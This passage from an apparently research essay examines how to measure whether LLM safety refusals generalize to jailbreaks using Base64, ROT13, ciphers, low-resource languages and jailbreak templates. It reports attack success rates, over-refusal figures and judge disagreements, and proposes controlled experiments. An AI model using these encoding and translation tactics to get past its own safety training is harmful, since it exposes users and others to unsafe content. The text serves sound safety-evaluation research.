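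If refusal is narrow because developers teach it late and with little data, they could add alignment data before post-training, the stages that turn a base model into a chat model. Some base models already refuse. Neuwinger and colleagues tested a Qwen3.5 base model on the requests from Deng and colleagues. In languages other than English, it gave unsafe answers 1.0 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for its chat version. It also refused 27.9 percent of prompts in a test of over-refusal, so its low rate of unsafe answers came at least partly from refusing. Its pretraining data is not public but may have included refusals, in instruction examples or chatbot conversations from the web.

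OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a more controlled experiment, which tested a broader kind of alignment than refusal. It was prompted by the worry that models trained on stories about dangerous AI might learn to behave like the AI in them. The researchers used three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well and another on the same number in which AI systems behave badly, while the third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

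As expected, on multiple-choice questions about similar situations, the copy trained on good behaviour chose the aligned action most often and the copy trained on bad behaviour chose it least often. In conversations, however, these two copies scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set of documents. One possible reason is that either set made alignment more salient to the model. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

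These results count against the simple version of the remedy, in which introducing data earlier in training automatically makes it generalize more widely. They are weaker evidence about refusal, since OpenAI used fictional scenarios instead of refusals and did not test unfamiliar languages or encodings. The data was also limited to 340 million tokens, which would be less than 0.01 percent of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, and the researchers acknowledge that more might be needed. Leaving out safety training made the effect of the documents easier to isolate, but it left open whether they would have helped later refusal training generalize.

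Timing within post-training seems to matter little for refusal. When Neuwinger and colleagues applied their multilingual training to the Apertus base model, the resulting model had 1.5 percent unsafe answers and 7.7 percent over-refusal. When they started from the finished chat model instead, it had 1.4 percent unsafe answers and 6.3 percent over-refusal.

Late training can also generalize widely. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They found improvements on dozens of tests, including in domains absent from the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. The contrast with the midtraining result suggests that rewarding good behaviour may generalize better than training on text about it, but the two projects differed in too many other ways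 to show that this explains their different results.

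## Testing the two kinds of novelty separately

Researchers need more than an attack success rate to tell whether a model could read the requests, or whether a gap in its safety data explains its answers. They can settle much of this by separating unclear responses from refusals, testing harmless prompts in the same format, and changing an open model's safety data.

### The answered share of clear responses

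The simplest correction leaves out the unclear responses. If a model answers B harmful prompts and refuses G, the answered share is

B / (B + G).

The letters come from the labels Wei and colleagues used, "bad bot" for answers and "good bot" for refusals. In one ROT13 example they labelled unclear, the model responded to a request for websites selling unlicensed guns with a list of websites for fonts.

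The published percentages imply the following counts out of 32 requests. The last three columns give the answers as a share of all 32 requests, the answered share, and the rate if every unclear response counted as an answer.

| Model and form | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Of all 32 | Answered share | Unclear counted as answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Base64 request and reply | 11 | 21 | 0 | 34% | 34% | 34% |
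| GPT-4, ROT13 | 5 | 7 | 20 | 16% | 42% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 request and reply | 1 | 2 | 29 | 3% | 33% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 request only | 0 | 17 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 47% |

GPT-4 looks safer in ROT13 than in Base64 on the raw rate, but slightly less safe on the answered share. In Base64, GPT-3.5 Turbo looks about ten times safer than GPT-4 on the raw rate, but no safer on the answered share.

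Three clear responses are far too few to support that last comparison. One answer in three is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere between about 6 and 79 percent, and five in 12 with a rate between 19 and 68 percent. Under two of the methods that combined Base64 with other instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered one request, refused none and gave 31 unclear responses, so its answered share among clear responses is 100 percent, based on a single response.

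The answered share is also a good estimate only if the prompts with clear responses are typical of the rest. They may not be, since GPT-4 decoded ordinary sentences in ROT13 much more accurately than improbable ones. A range is more cautious. If GPT-4 had understood all the ROT13 requests, it might have refused or answered every one that it actually misread, so its answer rate could be anywhere from 16 to 78 percent.

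A refusal does not prove that the model understood the request either. Let c again be the chance that the model understands a harmful request and r the chance that it refuses a request it understands. If it also refuses a share s of the requests it misreads, the answered share is

c(1 − r) / (c + s(1 − c)).

This equals 1 − r, the quantity of interest, only if s is zero or c is 1. A model that understands 20 percent of requests, refuses half of those, and refuses half of the ones it misreads would have an answered share of 17 percent instead of 50. GPT-3.5 Turbo may also refuse requests it misreads. When only the request was in Base64, it refused 17 requests and answered none, but it also got the harmless question in that format wrong. It may have refused because the text looked suspicious or because it recognized a few words.

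### Harmless tasks in the same format

To estimate c directly, researchers can give the model harmless tasks in the same format and count how many it handles correctly. Claude v1.3 had mixed results in Base64, so one task is not enough. With 100 tasks, the margin of error for c is at most about 10 percentage points.

If the harmless tasks are as easy to read as the harmful requests, dividing the share of unsafe answers by c estimates 1 − r. For example, if a model gives unsafe answers to 12 percent of harmful requests in a cipher and completes 40 percent of harmless tasks in it, then it answers about 30 percent of the harmful requests it understands. When c is close to zero, the estimate is meaningless, so the format can't be used to measure refusal.

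Including a format that the model can't read can still distort an average. Maskey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to decode harmless texts and harmful instructions in four ciphers, including Bacon's cipher, which no model could read. Across all four, Claude decoded 71 percent of the harmless texts perfectly and 46 percent of the harmful ones, a gap of 25 points. Excluding Bacon's cipher raises these figures to 95 and 61 percent and widens the gap to 34 points.

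The harmless tasks should also match the harmful ones in length, style and difficulty. Maskey and colleagues used harmless texts that ranged from news headlines to passages in Shakespearean style. They also had the models decode the openings of harmful answers, most of which presumably follow a stock pattern. With the Caesar cipher, GPT-4o perfectly decoded 95 percent of these openings, 90 percent of the harmless texts and 76 percent of the harmful instructions. Refusal of harmful content cannot explain why the harmful openings scored highest, so the type of text must also affect the scores.

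The instructions around the text also affect how much of it a model can read. Wei and colleagues told the models not to print the decoded ROT13 message, although GPT-4 deciphers text much better when it can write out its steps. A harmless test that let the model write out its steps would overstate how much it could read during the attack.

### Harmless twins and translation checks

Harmless twins, matched prompts in which something innocent replaces the dangerous part, show whether a model refuses because of the harm or because of the format. Maskey and colleagues' tests of safeguards for GPT-4o show why a harmless comparison is useful, although their harmless texts were not exact twins. One safeguard, a perplexity filter, removes text that a language model rates as very improbable. Another has GPT-4o check its own response for harm. The table shows the percentage of texts that GPT-4o decoded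 perfectly.

| Safeguard | Caesar, harmless | Caesar, harmful | Morse, harmless | Morse, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 76 | 86 | 86 |
| Perplexity filter | 10 | 6 | 90 | 86 |
| Self-check | 94 | 10 | 88 | 8 |

The filter blocked slightly more harmful Caesar text than the self-check did, but it also blocked nearly all the harmless Caesar text and did nothing against Morse code. Only the self-check distinguished harmful from harmless text. Maskey and colleagues count even its refusals as over-refusal, because the models only had to decode the instructions, not follow them.

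Harmless twins can also show that a model looks safe for the wrong reason. Neuwinger and colleagues tested an Apertus base model, which had no safety training, on their translated WildGuardMix prompts. It gave unsafe answers to only 3.1 percent of them, compared with 10.5 percent for the chat version. But the judge also classed 44.3 percent of the base model's replies to harmless twins as refusals, compared with 12.5 percent for the chat version, and in some languages the judge could score fewer than 30 replies. The low rate of unsafe answers therefore probably reflects unusable replies more than learned caution. On the HarmBench prompts, the base model gave unsafe answers more often than the chat version (14.2 percent compared with 10.3 percent).

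Good twins take effort to produce. Neuwinger and colleagues used HarmBench to generate candidates intended to be harmless, and an automatic judge accepted 61 percent of them. About three-quarters of the rejected ones were still unsafe. They also set aside requests that had a legitimate purpose but where a full answer would reveal harmful details, because refusing those is not clearly a mistake.

Tests in other languages also need their translations checked, since a mistranslated request may no longer be harmful. Ifebi and colleagues used Google Translate, and one of their French examples renders "violence or harm" as "violence or violence". That error hardly matters, but errors are likely to be more serious in Yoruba or Guaraní. They also translated the models' replies back into English before judging them. They acknowledge that this step works less well for the rarest languages, where a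 garbled refusal could be mistaken for an answer.

Human raters scored Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts in English, German, Ukrainian and eight other languages, but none from Africa or South Asia. Even among those 11, average naturalness ranged from 4.99 out of 5 for English to 3.38 for Greek, with only one or two raters per language. The high overall score is therefore little evidence about how natural the translations are in Zulu or Amharic, where researchers most need human ratings.

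### Changing one kind of novelty at a time

These controls can show that a model understands a harmful request and answers it anyway, but not that a gap in the safety data is the reason. To show that, researchers need to change only the safety data.

The best starting point is an open base model with a public corpus. Researchers choose a format that the model can read and search all its training data for refusals in that format, including any instruction data from midtraining. They then train three copies of the model on the same number of harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with answers:

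- The first copy gets every example in plain English.
- The second gets some of the examples, both harmful and harmless, in the chosen format.
- The third gets the same examples in a different unusual format.

All three copies have the same pretraining, so the chosen format is equally familiar to them from pretraining. Only its novelty relative to the safety data differs. The third copy controls for the possibility that any added variety makes a model more cautious. The harmless examples keep the model from learning to refuse the format itself. Neuwinger and colleagues saw a similar risk in their data. Almost all the short requests would have been paired with refusals, so they added 25,103 short harmless ones.

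Suppose that all three copies give unsafe answers to 2 percent of new harmful requests in English. When the requests are in the chosen format, the rate is 40 percent for the English-only copy, 32 percent for the copy trained on a different format, and 5 percent for the copy trained on the chosen format. Training on the chosen format therefore lowers the rate by 35 points, of which 8 could come from variety in general and 27 are specific to the format. If all three copies also read the format equally well and refuse few of the requests' harmless counterparts, this result would strongly support the mismatched-generalization argument.

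Several other results would count against the idea that a gap in the safety data causes the failure. If the English-only copy refused almost as reliably in the chosen format as in English, refusal would have generalized to a format the safety data didn't cover. If adding refusal examples in the chosen format made no difference, something else would be causing the failure. If examples in the other format helped just as much, the model would have needed more variety rather than that particular format. A single format could give any of these results by chance, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment with several formats and training runs.

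An invented code also lets researchers vary pretraining novelty. Before safety training, they would train one copy of the model on harmless prose in the code, with no requests or replies, and another on the same prose in plain English. They would then put two versions of each copy through safety training, one with coded examples and one without. The argument predicts a different result for each of the four combinations.

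| | No coded safety examples | Coded safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| No coded prose | Mostly unclear responses | Unclear responses, or refusal of everything in the code |
| Coded prose | Unsafe answers to coded requests | Refusal of harmful coded requests, answers to harmless ones |

The test set needs about 290 harmful requests per model to reliably detect a difference between 20 and 30 percent. With 32, as in the 2023 experiment, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 33 percentage points or more.

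Existing experiments have used parts of this design. The past-tense study added refusals in the missing form but did not compare it with another form, and the tests on 16 held-out languages varied the language instead of the format. Neuwinger and colleagues also trained on jailbreak templates, some filled with harmful requests and others with harmless ones. The table shows the results for requests in these templates, before training and after both stages.

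| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% / 0.5% | 8.2% / 10.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 31.8% / 0.2% | 5.3% / 8.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 22.3% / 1.0% | 10.0% / 21.3% |

The training nearly eliminated unsafe answers, with only a small rise in over-refusal for Llama and Apertus. But no copy received the same training without the templates, so the ordinary refusals in the data might have caused most of the reduction. Adding that comparison would make the experiment a direct test of coverage.

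### How the scoring rule changes the gap

Even a well-designed experiment can give opposite results under different scoring rules. Suppose a model understands every harmful request in English but only 30 percent of them in Zulu. In both languages, it refuses 90 percent of the requests it understands and answers the rest, and it gives irrelevant replies to those it doesn't understand. Counting only unsafe answers gives 10 percent in English and 3 percent in Zulu, so Zulu looks safer. Counting every non-refusal gives 10 percent in English and 73 percent in Zulu, so Zulu looks more dangerous. Counting unsafe answers as a share of the requests the model understands gives 10 percent in both languages.

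GPT-4's 2023 responses show the same effect in real data. The gap between ROT13 and plain English is about 13 points if only answers count, 38 points on the answered share, and 72 points if every non-refusal counts.

Ifebi and colleagues and Neuwinger and colleagues tested the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, under different rules.

| | Ifebi and colleagues | Neuwinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
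| What counts as a success | Any coherent reply that is not a refusal | An unsafe answer |
| Harmful requests | 385 from AdvBench | 200 from HarmBench, in several versions |
| Translation | Google Translate | A language model, with automatic checks |
| Judge | WildGuard, on replies translated into English | GPT-OSS-Safeguard 120B |
| Best-resourced languages | About 8% (tier 1 average) | 9.9% (English) |
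| Other languages | Nearly 80% (tier 4 average) | 15.9% (average of 59 languages) |

The two studies roughly agree where the model understands nearly everything, but one finds a gap of about 70 points and the other a gap of 6. The scoring rule probably explains much of this difference, but perhaps not all of it. The average of 59 languages includes many that Llama knows well, while tier 4 contains only five of the rarest. The requests, translations and judges also differ. Researchers would have to score the same responses under both rules to isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

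Reporting both refusals and unsafe answers would also let researchers estimate c, the share of requests the model understands. If the model refuses only requests it understands, then c is the share of unsafe answers plus the share of refusals. For example, if 85 percent of responses were non-refusals and 15 percent were unsafe answers, the model would have refused 15 percent of the requests and understood 30 percent, so it would have refused half of the requests it understood.

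Even when only unsafe answers are counted, judges can disagree about which answers are unsafe. Neuwinger and colleagues had other models re-judge a sample that deliberately included many responses their main judge had called unsafe. Llama 3.3 70B called only 523 of those 1,134 responses unsafe, mainly because the main judge also counted partial answers and information with both harmful and harmless uses. The estimated gap between translated and English requests also depended on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench, it was 5.7 points with the main judge, 8.8 with Llama Guard 4 and 10.5 with Llama 3.3 70B.

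The number of attempts can affect the results as much as the judge does. In a test of Llama 3.1 8B with ten jailbreak templates per request, the average template drew an unsafe answer 19.2 percent of the time, but at least one of the ten succeeded for 60 percent of the requests. A study that allows ten attempts in a new format and one in plain English would therefore find a large gap between the two even if the format had no effect.
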